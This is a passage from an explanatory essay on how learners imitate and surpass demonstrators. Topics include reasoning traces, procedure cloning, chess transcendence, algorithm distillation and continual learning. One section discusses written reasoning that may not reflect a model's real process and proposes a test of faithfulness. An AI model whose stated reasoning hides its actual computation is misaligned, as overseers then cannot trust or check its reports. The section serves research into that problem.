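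Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, returned to the version with a new graph in every prompt and measured how many steps models could plan without writing anything down. They trained each model on paths of a single length and counted it as successful if it did detectably better than guessing. A tiny transformer managed three steps after the start, which fits the earlier failures, since the shortest paths in those tests had four. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

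Models are more limited in discovering how to search than in carrying out the search. Models trained on five-step paths could sometimes solve eight-step ones, while those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to plan at least fifteen steps because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones.

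When Xu and colleagues instead trained a model on answers with the backward search written out, it solved twenty-step paths, the longest they tried, after only 20 updates to its weights.

### Recording how the expert decided

Robots and game-playing programs can benefit from the same kind of record. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, used computer programs as experts, so every stage of each decision was available. In one task, the expert finds its way through a maze by breadth-first search. It marks the squares next to the start, then the squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then traces the route back to find the best first move.

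Ordinary behaviour cloning keeps only the maze s and the chosen move a. Procedure cloning also keeps a series of snapshots of the search, x₀ to x_L, and trains the network to predict them in order before it predicts the move:

L = − Σ [log p(x₀ | s) + log p(x₁ | s, x₀) + … + log p(a | s, x₀, …, x_L)]

Without the snapshots, this loss becomes the behaviour cloning loss. In the maze, each snapshot depends only on the one before, so the network can learn a single stage of the search and apply it repeatedly. When the network controls the agent, it generates the snapshots itself instead of calling the original search program.

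On mazes with a changed layout, procedure cloning succeeded every time and behaviour cloning never did. In a simulated robot task, procedure cloning scored 83.9%, against 78.2% for the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues also found that predicting the snapshots of the search as steps towards the action could work better than predicting them as an extra output alongside the action. A network that predicts the search separately may learn to describe it without using it to choose a move.

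Recording a person's decisions is harder because nobody can log the stages of their thinking. *Thought Cloning* (2023) proposes using recordings of people who think aloud while they act, but its experiments used artificial thoughts in a simulated world. Agents that learned to produce both thoughts and actions did better than agents trained by behaviour cloning, including on unfamiliar tasks. However, the students who balanced Bratko's simulated pole couldn't describe their method well enough to program it, so a spoken record of such a skill might leave out an essential part of it.

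### Searches with dead ends

Even a full explanation of a correct answer usually omits the ideas that failed. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether those failures are worth recording. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target is 53. A short answer is 3 + 4 = 7, 10 × 6 = 60, 60 − 7 = 53. Someone searching for it might first try 10 × 4 = 40, find that 40, 3 and 6 can't make 53, and go back.

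The researchers generated 500,000 problems and trained two identical transformers from scratch. One was trained on the shortest correct solution to every problem. The other was trained on written records of searches by twelve simple programs, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. The programs often stopped without finding a solution, so only about 57% of the records contained one. The second model was therefore trained on about 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the first.

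The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the one trained on perfect solutions solved 25.73%. Part of this gap comes from having several tries. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct solution appeared anywhere in what the model wrote, and a model that searches can test many possibilities before it stops. But it still had to learn to use those tries. The searches it wrote averaged about two arithmetic errors each, but fewer than 1% of the positions it explored were invalid.

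The positions the model visited overlapped only partly with those of any one of the twelve programs, so it hadn't simply copied one of them. Its average success was slightly lower than theirs. The models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the programs could solve, only after further training that rewarded correct answers.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

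Language models can also provide the demonstrations that other language models learn from. In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning freely available models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. They followed instructions better and sounded like ChatGPT, but fell short of it on facts, programming and problem solving. People who compared the answers had trouble noticing the difference, so someone running a casual test could easily have mistaken the style for ability.

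The study concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model than to collect more answers for it to copy. Within two years, however, imitation was transferring much more problem-solving ability, because the recordings now included the reasoning as well as the answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce long traces in which they try an approach, check it, and sometimes abandon it.

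Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on about 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition with only 30 problems, rose from 5 correct answers (16.7%) to 17 (56.7%). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6%. Gains on other tests were smaller but consistent, such as from 48.9% to 57.0% in programming.

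The base model in 2025 was also far better than those of 2023, which may explain part of the difference. A more informative comparison within the study used the same base model. Training it on short worked solutions lowered its AIME score to 13.3%, while training it on about 4,600 long traces raised the score to 40.0%. The short solutions came from a different source, so length wasn't the only difference. Even so, the result suggests that short, tidy solutions can be poor training material for a model that already knows the mathematics.

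### What in a trace matters

Li and colleagues then damaged the 4,618 traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 56.7% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
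| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

(The traces with wrong answers were a separate set of the same size.)

Wrong answers and many wrong digits in the traces did little harm, but putting the steps in random order removed the whole benefit. The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. A model can apparently learn when to check a result even if the result in the example is wrong.

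The conclusion has limits. The model could hardly do mathematics at all when every digit was replaced, so content matters once it is bad enough. A trace with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of correct steps. Differences of two or three points mean little because two of the four tests are short.

The model trained on shuffled steps is a good example of copying style without ability. More than 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned the words people use when they change their minds, but not when changing one's mind helps.

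### Teaching a procedure or bringing one out

The traces may have produced these results by teaching the model a new procedure, or by bringing out one it had learned in earlier training but rarely used.

Several findings favour the second explanation. The 17,000 traces are tiny compared with the model's earlier training data. Changing fewer than 5% of the model's weights worked about as well as changing them all. Traces with half their digits wrong can't have taught the model arithmetic, so it must already have had that ability.

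Li and colleagues also had the base model answer each problem repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. On a test of olympiad problems, the base model needed 2 to 16 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's single answer. The same was true of the other models they tried. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and gained little from the traces. The traces thus helped most where the base model could already find the answer some of the time.

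But someone with an answer key had to pick out the base model's correct attempt, while the fine-tuned model had to settle on an answer by itself. Learning to recognise and abandon a wrong approach would add to what the base model could do. The base model's responses to AIME problems averaged 825 tokens and contained no words such as "wait". After training on the long traces, the responses averaged 15,902 tokens and 261 such words. If the base model could already reason this way, it almost never did so unprompted.

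Small networks provide clearer evidence that recorded reasoning can teach a procedure, because the Countdown model and the tiny path-star transformer had no earlier training from which they could have learned one. Xu and colleagues first taught the transformer to write out the backward search, then gradually removed the written steps from its training data. It could eventually plan six steps on graphs with two arms without writing them out. When trained on answers alone, it had never learned to plan more than three.

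For large language models, both explanations are probably partly right. The models can already perform most of the individual steps, and training on the traces helps them combine those steps into a longer search with checks. A better test would use problems that the base model fails to solve even in thousands of attempts. If training on traces made the model solve many of them reliably, it would be hard to argue that the base model already had the ability. Researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning.

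### When the written reasoning is not the real process

A reasoning trace is also recorded behaviour, and it may not describe how its writer reached the answer. Someone might add 47 and 38 by changing the sum to 50 + 35, then write out the column method because a teacher expects it. A model trained on that page would learn the column method, which works but isn't how the person got the answer.

The risk depends on where the trace comes from. The snapshots in procedure cloning are the expert program's actual computations. A language model's trace is at least part of how the model produces its answer, because each new token depends on the text before it. But the network may also perform computations that never appear in the text. A person's explanation may be a reconstruction. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

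*The Depth Ceiling* suggests that a model's written steps are most likely to matter when it can't solve the task without them. On a path-star puzzle with three steps, a large model can find the answer silently, so any search it writes out may have played no part in finding it. With twenty steps, no model in the study could plan the route without writing, so the writing was almost certainly part of the search. Xu and colleagues cite a supporting 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning tends to reflect the model's real process.

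This evidence comes from symmetrical puzzles with no useful hints, but most real problems offer shortcuts. A tester could check whether a particular model relies on its written trace by changing one step, such as replacing 8 with 5 in the backward search, and letting the model continue. If the final path still began with the original first step, the model was probably relying on something else.

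## Learners that outperform their demonstrators

A learner that does better than everyone it copied can't simply be matching their behaviour. It may have found a better method than theirs, or it may use the same method and make fewer slips.

### The clean-up effect

Michie's group first saw machines beat their trainers by making fewer slips. In 1969, Michie and Chambers had a program called BOXES learn pole-balancing from a person. The program divided the possible situations into boxes and recorded which way the person pushed in each one. Michie later quoted the pair's explanation of how such a program could surpass its trainer. A person's pushes vary within a box, and a single wrong push can drop the pole. The program always pushes the way the person pushed more often in that box, so the person's errors are "averaged out".

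If the person pushes the right way 80% of the time in every box, their chance of making ten correct pushes in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while the program pushes the right way every time.

Michie lists four tasks in which clones surpassed the people they copied: balancing a pole, flying a simulated aircraft, operating a simulated crane and scheduling a telephone production line. Michie and Camacho report that their autopilots controlled a simulated F-16 more tightly than the human pilot had. The crane is a harder test of skill, because the load swings on its rope and the operator has to stop the swing before setting the load down. Sammut (1996) reports in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* that clones outperformed their trainers at this too, but coped badly with disturbances or new starting conditions.

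BOXES outperformed its demonstrator even though it was a lookup table, so a learner can do this without any generative capacity. It is enough for the demonstrator to be usually right and make occasional mistakes.

In all four tasks, the best clones came from recordings of one person. A likely reason is that people use different methods, as the flight-simulator pilots did, and a mixture of their actions may not follow any of them properly. In later work on chess, however, combining the play of many people had an advantage.

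### Why sampling can't beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study models that earn a higher average reward than the best expert behind their data. They assume that every expert answers the same range of questions equally often, and that the learner has unlimited data. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. If k experts have average rewards R₁ to R_k, a model that picks its answers at random with these probabilities earns

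R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so this model never beats the best expert.

Developers can change how a program picks answers without changing the model's weights. The usual setting for this is the temperature, τ, which turns each probability p(a) into

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers b. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. If a model gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.69, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.98. Near zero, the program always picks the likeliest move. The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

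Picking the likeliest move amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Suppose three chess players face positions with one right move and one wrong one. Each player is right in 60% of positions, and their mistakes are independent. A model trained on all three gives the right move a probability equal to the share of players who would choose it:

| Players who are right | Share of positions | Right when sampling | Right when taking the likeliest move |
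|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| **All positions** | **100%** | **60%** | **64.8%** |

The model that samples its moves is only as good as a single player, who is right in 60% of positions. The model that always takes the likeliest move is right whenever at least two of the three players are. All three are right in 21.6% of positions and exactly two in 43.2%, so this model is right in 64.8%. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

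The gain depends on the players making independent mistakes. If all three players misjudged the same positions, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time. A vote can make a shared weakness worse, because the model would always fall into a trap that catches 70% of weak players.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's errors are random. Suppose a player finds the best of four moves 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. The player then makes the best move 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so a model at near-zero temperature always makes the best one. The same clean-up effect would help a learner that copied an adult who forgot to carry in one sum out of twenty, because the most likely answer is the one with the carry.

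The right move can have the highest average probability even when most players don't know it, provided that their guesses are spread out. If one specialist knows the right move and two other players guess evenly among four moves that include it, the right move gets an average probability of 50% and each wrong one about 17%.

### Learning from weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next character in written records of games. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models were never given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels.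 A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 1, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 did not surpass the players in their training data. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached ratings of about 1500, which put the first model several hundred points above any player it was trained on. Lowering the temperature changed only how the program picked moves from the same predictions. The third model did not surpass 1500 at any temperature.

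The improvement came mostly from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games by the first model. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

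But a simple count of votes can't explain all of this play. After about the fifteenth move, almost every position is new, so the model has no recorded votes to count and has to estimate what players like those in the data would do. Like Karvonen's chess networks, which kept track of the board internally, it must have learned something that applies beyond the recorded games. The recordings taught it to play roughly as those players would in new positions, and the low temperature then removed many of their errors.

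Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less varied. Random errors may account for much of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't fully explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied less in the data with the higher rating limit. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only three collections of games and leaves out most of the middlegame. Better players might also agree more because more of them find the right move. None of the three models got clearly beyond 1500, so the size of the network may be partly responsible for the limit. Training a much larger network on the same games would help to separate these explanations.

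Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading test, so the effect isn't confined to chess. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it offers no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Three ways to combine experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as one of three ways a model can outperform all its sources. The researchers invented a world of people, places and other things with fictional names, linked by facts such as who was born where. They simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, who wrote short paragraphs about this world. Because the names were fictional, a language model could learn the facts only from these experts.

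The first way, skill denoising, is like a vote among the experts. It works if they write about the same things and make unrelated mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The right answer can get the most votes even when four experts in five are wrong, because their wrong answers are scattered. If the answer is a country and 80 experts spread their wrong answers over 40 countries, each wrong country gets about two votes and the right one gets 20.

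Skill selection works even if people share the same misconceptions, as long as they write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right about 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law, a model that samples from its predictions is right about law with probability

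0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The same holds for cryptography if the cryptographer writes 80% of the text on that subject. The model then scores 78%, better than either expert, even without a lower temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone writes equally often about everything.

Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, a and b, a model can surpass both in this way only if

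E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

For each question, r is how well an expert does on it and g is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. E is the average over all questions. On average, the expert who does better on a question must also write more about it. In the experiment, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

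Skill generalization applies to questions that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert might write that Mira was born in Tovia, and another that the capital of Tovia is Senn. The model must combine these facts to name the capital of the country where Mira was born. A model with a billion weights was trained on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of such two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined different experts' knowledge, against a baseline of 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Rewording the paragraphs about single facts raised it slightly, to 37%.

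When the model could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% of the questions. Abreu and colleagues count this as selection, because once the model has written "Tovia", each remaining fact is known to at least one expert.

Denoising and selection don't require a generative capacity, because every test question is about something the experts wrote about. A program could count the answers the experts gave to each question and print the most common one. It would beat every expert but couldn't answer a new question. Chess needs more than such a table only because most of its positions are new.

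Combining facts from different experts is better evidence of a generative capacity, since no stored answer exists. The 34% result shows that this capacity was weak when the model had to answer without writing out its steps. Answers with written steps arguably still count as evidence, even if each step is only a lookup, because the model applies a two-step method to combinations that no expert had produced. But it learned that method from the examples. None of the three ways of outperforming demonstrators includes discovering a method that no demonstrator used, which Abreu and colleagues leave to later work.

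### Robots that can move better than their operators

An expert may also perform badly because of the equipment. Many people control robot arms with a joystick that moves the arm along only one axis at a time. To reach a cup that is ahead, to the left and lower down, the operator makes three separate movements and switches modes between them, even though the arm could get there in one diagonal movement.

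Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, recorded people using a joystick to make a robot arm pick up and move an object. A cloned policy, which copies each separate movement in the recordings, took 100 seconds to do this on the real arm. A policy trained by the researchers' own method took 12 seconds.

One method ignores the operator's actions and uses the recordings to estimate how close each situation is to the goal. A situation that comes n steps before the end of a recording gets a value of δⁿ, where δ is a number below 1. With δ = 0.9, the goal has a value of 1 and a situation eight steps earlier has 0.43. The robot then practises, and its reward for each step is the increase in this value.

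The difficulty is that a shortcut passes through situations absent from the recordings. An earlier version of the method gave such situations low values, which discouraged the robot from exploring them. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose an expert on a five-by-five grid can't move diagonally and takes eight steps to the opposite corner, along two edges. The robot happens to cross the middle in four diagonal steps. The method is confident about the values at both ends of this route, so it spaces the exponents evenly between them:

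| Diagonal steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent steps from the goal | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Value | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1 |

Each diagonal step now counts for as much progress as two of the expert's steps, so reinforcement learning favours the shortcut. In a grid test of this kind, only this method found the diagonal. In a simulated maze where the experts could accelerate only gently, the method reached the goal in every run, while a cloned policy reached it in 12%.

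Li and colleagues' robot learned a way of moving that no operator had shown, but it did so by practising. The recordings' contribution was a measure of progress, and imitation alone left the robot at the operator's pace. Programs that play games against themselves have gone much further beyond human players, also by practising with a score.

That measure assumes the expert wanted only to reach the final situation. The person who walked past the potted plant might have wanted to water it. A robot that went straight to the exit would then be faster but do the job worse. Li and colleagues accept that their method suits tasks with a clear end state and doesn't easily extend to others.

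### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

All these learners beat their demonstrators through something added to plain imitation, or through a favourable mixture of experts. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training task itself can demand more ability than the demonstrators had. The argument, by a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, has two premises:

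1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving a high probability to the words that actually came next, and not for producing any words that a person might plausibly have written.
2. Predicting the actual words can take more ability than writing them did.

It follows that the training objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement once a model is as able as the people who wrote the text.

The first premise describes the logarithmic loss correctly. To support the second, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone could write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that processes text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find its factors. For primes with hundreds of digits, multiplying is still easy, but factoring the product is far beyond an ordinary person.

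Other, less artificial texts pose the same problem. The results section of a scientific article reports experimental outcomes that the scientists may have been unable to predict. A songwriter can spend an hour on a verse, while a model has only a fixed amount of computation for each word. Even nonsense is easier to invent than to predict. If someone makes up a string of meaningless words ending in "mongo", a reader who gave that word a probability of one in a million would have a loss of 13.8 on it, compared with 1.6 for a reader who knew the speaker well enough to give it 20%.

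A model might have more ability than its imitations reveal, because a good prediction of a weak writer is weak writing. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict and act out that person's errors, but is less error-prone herself. Karvonen's chess network gives this idea some support, since it could play better than the weak players it was imitating.

The argument shows that the objective has no ceiling at human level, but not that training will reach or pass that level. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't factor large numbers, even though doing so would lower their loss on a page of such numbers. Similarly, the loss in the path-star puzzle rewarded a backward search, but ordinary training usually failed to produce one. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put it, the lowest possible loss reveals little about the loss a particular system will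 achieve, which depends on the system's design and limits.

Another reader replied that this misses the point, since the essay was only about what training rewards. That is a fair defence of the conclusion that human ability is not an upper limit. But the essay also concludes that the models' task is harder than "being an actual human", and that comparison is uneven because it sets perfect prediction of text against a person's ordinary performance. People also face tasks that nobody completes perfectly, such as predicting exactly what their eyes will register next. One could say that those tasks require superhuman ability too, yet people remain at a human level.

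A tester who wants to find out whether a model has met such a demand has to look for an ability that the writers didn't need. Karvonen's network had a modest ability of this kind. It estimated the players' strength, which the players didn't have to do to choose a move.

Yudkowsky also concludes that a system trained on a task so different from being human would be unlikely to think as people do. If that is right, better prediction could give a model more of people's abilities while making its inner process less like theirs. The Othello and orbit experiments suggest that this depends on whether a shortcut predicts the data just as well.

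## Whether a learner can acquire the expert's ability to keep learning

A clone that outperforms its demonstrators usually stays at the level it had when its training ended. The chess models that reached ratings of about 1500 will play no better in their thousandth game than in their first, while a weak human player may improve a great deal over a thousand games. Ryle counted this kind of improvement as part of being skilled. A recording that covered years of someone's practice would show how they improved, so a learner might be able to copy the improvement too.

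### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitation can't give today's networks the ability to keep learning. Suppose a program called a deep Q network teaches itself the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random moves and adjusts its weights over a million steps, making moves that lead to points more likely. A transformer then trains on the complete record of this process, predicting each move from the ones before. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

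The transformer may play as well as the Q network did by the end of the record. Byrnes asks what would happen over the next ten million moves. The Q network would go on adjusting its weights and might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, for three reasons:

1. Once training ends, the transformer's weights are fixed. It can learn only from its context, which is the text or the moves it is currently processing.
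2. The Q network improves through millions of weight updates, many of which build on earlier ones.
3. A transformer with fixed weights can't, in practice, reproduce the effect of so many updates.

The first premise describes how developers normally use these models, though they can train a model further. The second premise is true of the Q network and probably of anyone who spends years learning a profession. It is less true of small improvements. For example, a player who keeps losing to the same opponent may only need to find one weak spot.

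Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which an experiment could test. Researchers would record many Q networks as they trained, but stop recording while the scores were still rising. They would then train a transformer on these histories and check whether it kept improving past the highest score in its data. Byrnes suggested a test of this kind and thought it was a bad sign that the research he had read didn't include one.

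Byrnes accepts that imitation could work in principle for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, which could consider every possible program, find the Q network's learning algorithm among them and run it. But a real transformer can only learn functions that its design allows. In a related exchange, another researcher replied that imitation could improve or select the learning algorithm that a system runs. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if engineers had already written a family of learning algorithms and imitation only had to find the right one. The system would then keep learning because its code would keep changing its weights.

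### Whether notes can replace new weights

Several readers replied that when a language model discovers something useful while fixing a bug, it can write itself a note and read it the next time. With a long enough context, such notes might replace weight updates.

Byrnes's answer depends on how a transformer processes text. Information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a token, and later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones, so a model with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence per token. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, so a model that writes a thousand tokens can perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence. But only the token itself returns to the first layer, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a weight update can change billions of numbers at once.

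The path-star experiments partly support the readers' view, since models could plan much longer paths when they wrote out the search. But each written step was only a simple lookup, whereas Byrnes is concerned with notes about ideas the model has never learned.

Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra. Someone puts a linear algebra textbook into its context and asks questions that the book doesn't answer. Almost every sentence in the book explains unfamiliar terms using other unfamiliar terms. A student would work through it for weeks, and her brain would change along the way, so that a page that made no sense in the first week would be clear in the fifth. The model has to make sense of the page from scratch for every token, within the same number of layers. On this view, any notes the model writes only add more text that it has to process in the same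 way.

One reader doubted that the notes would stay unintelligible, because a model could write many explanations of a matrix, find out which ones helped, and rely on those afterwards. Reinforcement learning might also train it to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. Byrnes predicted that no such text could get the model through linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment, but a laboratory could if it were able to filter its training data thoroughly enough.

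Developers also have ways of moving what a model learns in context into its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on how AI systems might keep learning after training, describes one called context distillation. Engineers train the model to make the same predictions without a document as it made with the document in its context. The essay reports that large pretrained models lose much less earlier knowledge through such updates than small ones do, though researchers long feared this loss. It finds current models weakest at cumulative learning, in which each new subject makes the next one easier to learn.

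If context distillation worked well enough, a developer would have a system that kept improving. Byrnes would say the improvement came from the program that updates the weights. On that view, the recordings of human experts wouldn't have supplied the learning process.

### A network that copied learning histories

The best-known attempt to copy a learning process is algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested on small simulated tasks. They first ran a reinforcement learning program on thousands of tasks and saved every history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilful ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the program's actions:

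L = − Σ log P(action | present situation, all earlier situations, actions and rewards)

The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, but the context includes several earlier attempts at the task. Because the program whose attempts are recorded keeps improving, the model has to predict a next attempt that is slightly better than the last. A transformer that learned this pattern could improve at a new task without any change to its weights.

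In one task, called Dark Room, the learner starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It sees only its own position and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. It then starts again with the goal in the same place. After training, the transformer explored in its early attempts and went to the goal in later ones. A comparison network, trained only on recordings of experts, failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. An expert that already knows the goal's location doesn't need to search for it, so the recordings contain no searching to copy.

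The transformer also needed a context spanning two to four attempts to learn nearly as well as possible. With a context much shorter than one attempt, it couldn't compare the present attempt with an earlier one.

The histories therefore taught something that expert demonstrations didn't. By the definition used for the recorded sums, this is a learning capacity, since the transformer got better at unfamiliar tasks through experience. It is a narrow one. In each task the learner has to discover only a few bits of information:

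| Task | Possible answers | Information to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten slot machines | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Goal in Dark Room | 81 | 6.3 bits |
| Goal in the larger Dark Room | 289 | 8.2 bits |
| Hidden key and hidden door | 6,561 | 12.7 bits |

To solve Dark Room, an agent only needs to search the squares in some order, remember where the reward appeared, and go back there. The transformer could have learned this fixed rule without reproducing any of the weight updates of the program it imitated. Byrnes similarly objects that this line of research seldom separates learning what the teacher discovered from learning how the teacher learns. For example, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat an opponent in a video game, and then wins in five minutes with the same trick, has learned the trick but not necessarily how to find such tricks.

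The slot machines are the best evidence against that objection. During training, the odd-numbered machines were the better ones 95% of the time. In the test, the even-numbered ones were. A learner that had memorised which machines tend to pay would have done badly, but the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. That algorithm is very simple, though. One common version plays the machine with the highest value of

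average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. It needs to keep only a count and an average for each machine, which is far less than the weights of a Q network.

Laskin and colleagues also report that the transformer learned from fewer attempts than the original program. This was partly because the program had run many copies at once, while the transformer imitated one copy's history. When they kept only every tenth attempt from a history, the transformer learned to improve in larger jumps. But the original program's final scores were slightly higher. The histories ran until the program had finished improving, so the experiment couldn't show whether the transformer would go beyond the best play in its data.

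One of Byrnes's readers tried something closer to the missing test, using a small recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The reader trained it on 50-step records of a slot-machine algorithm and reported that the network kept learning properly up to the hundredth step. This counts against the strongest reading of Byrnes's argument, but again only for an algorithm that needs to store a few numbers.

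### Larger versions of the experiment

Later researchers had trouble extending the method. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting the histories can require training thousands of reinforcement learning programs. It also warns that the ability to learn in context is unstable and can fade with further training, as the network begins to rely on what its weights already contain.

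An easier way to get learning histories is to fake them. Engineers take one expert policy, add a lot of random noise to its actions, and gradually reduce the noise so the record looks like a learner improving. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared such records with real learning histories in a version of Dark Room where some actions carried a penalty. The network trained on the artificial records failed in environments outside its training range. The study's explanation is that fading noise doesn't resemble real learning. A beginner notices the result of a mistake and tries something else, but random errors don't depend on what happened before.

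In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks, from driving and robot control to heating buildings. They write that algorithm distillation had generalised poorly to unseen tasks at this scale, so they instead trained the network to take a shuffled set of situations, actions and rewards from a task and predict what an expert would do in one further situation. They tested it on 46 tasks kept out of training.

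When the network received expert examples of the new tasks, it reached 102% of the demonstrator's score in simulated driving, 100% and 92% in two other groups of tasks, and 78% in a fourth. Without examples, it filled its context with its own attempts and did about as well in eight of the ten groups. It did worse in the other two, both made up of robot manipulation tasks, where good actions are harder to find by chance.

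These results are broader than those from Dark Room, but the network was always trained to reproduce the expert's finished behaviour. As it received more examples, the range of actions it might take narrowed. This fits a learner identifying which of many familiar kinds of task it faces, rather than one inventing strategies its demonstrators lacked. Polubarov and colleagues say that the network's ability to explore is still limited, and that it can't transfer to a wholly new kind of environment because each group of tasks has its own input and output parts.

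### Learning Go from people and from practice

If imitation can't pass on much of the ability to improve, the system could instead practise and change its weights as it does. The clearest comparison comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network trained to predict moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

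David Silver and colleagues describe the training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). For each position, the process ran like this:

1. The network gave every possible move a probability, p(a), and estimated the winner, v.
2. A search program used these numbers to examine 1,600 possible continuations, and produced better probabilities, q(a).
3. The program chose a move from q and carried on against itself until the game ended with a result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
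4. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the following loss, plus a small penalty on large weights:

L = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

The second term is a form of the behaviour cloning loss, with the search program as the expert. So AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated a stronger version of itself. Once the network had learned from the results of the search, the next search started from a better network and produced better moves to imitate. A collection of human games can't improve while a learner trains on it.

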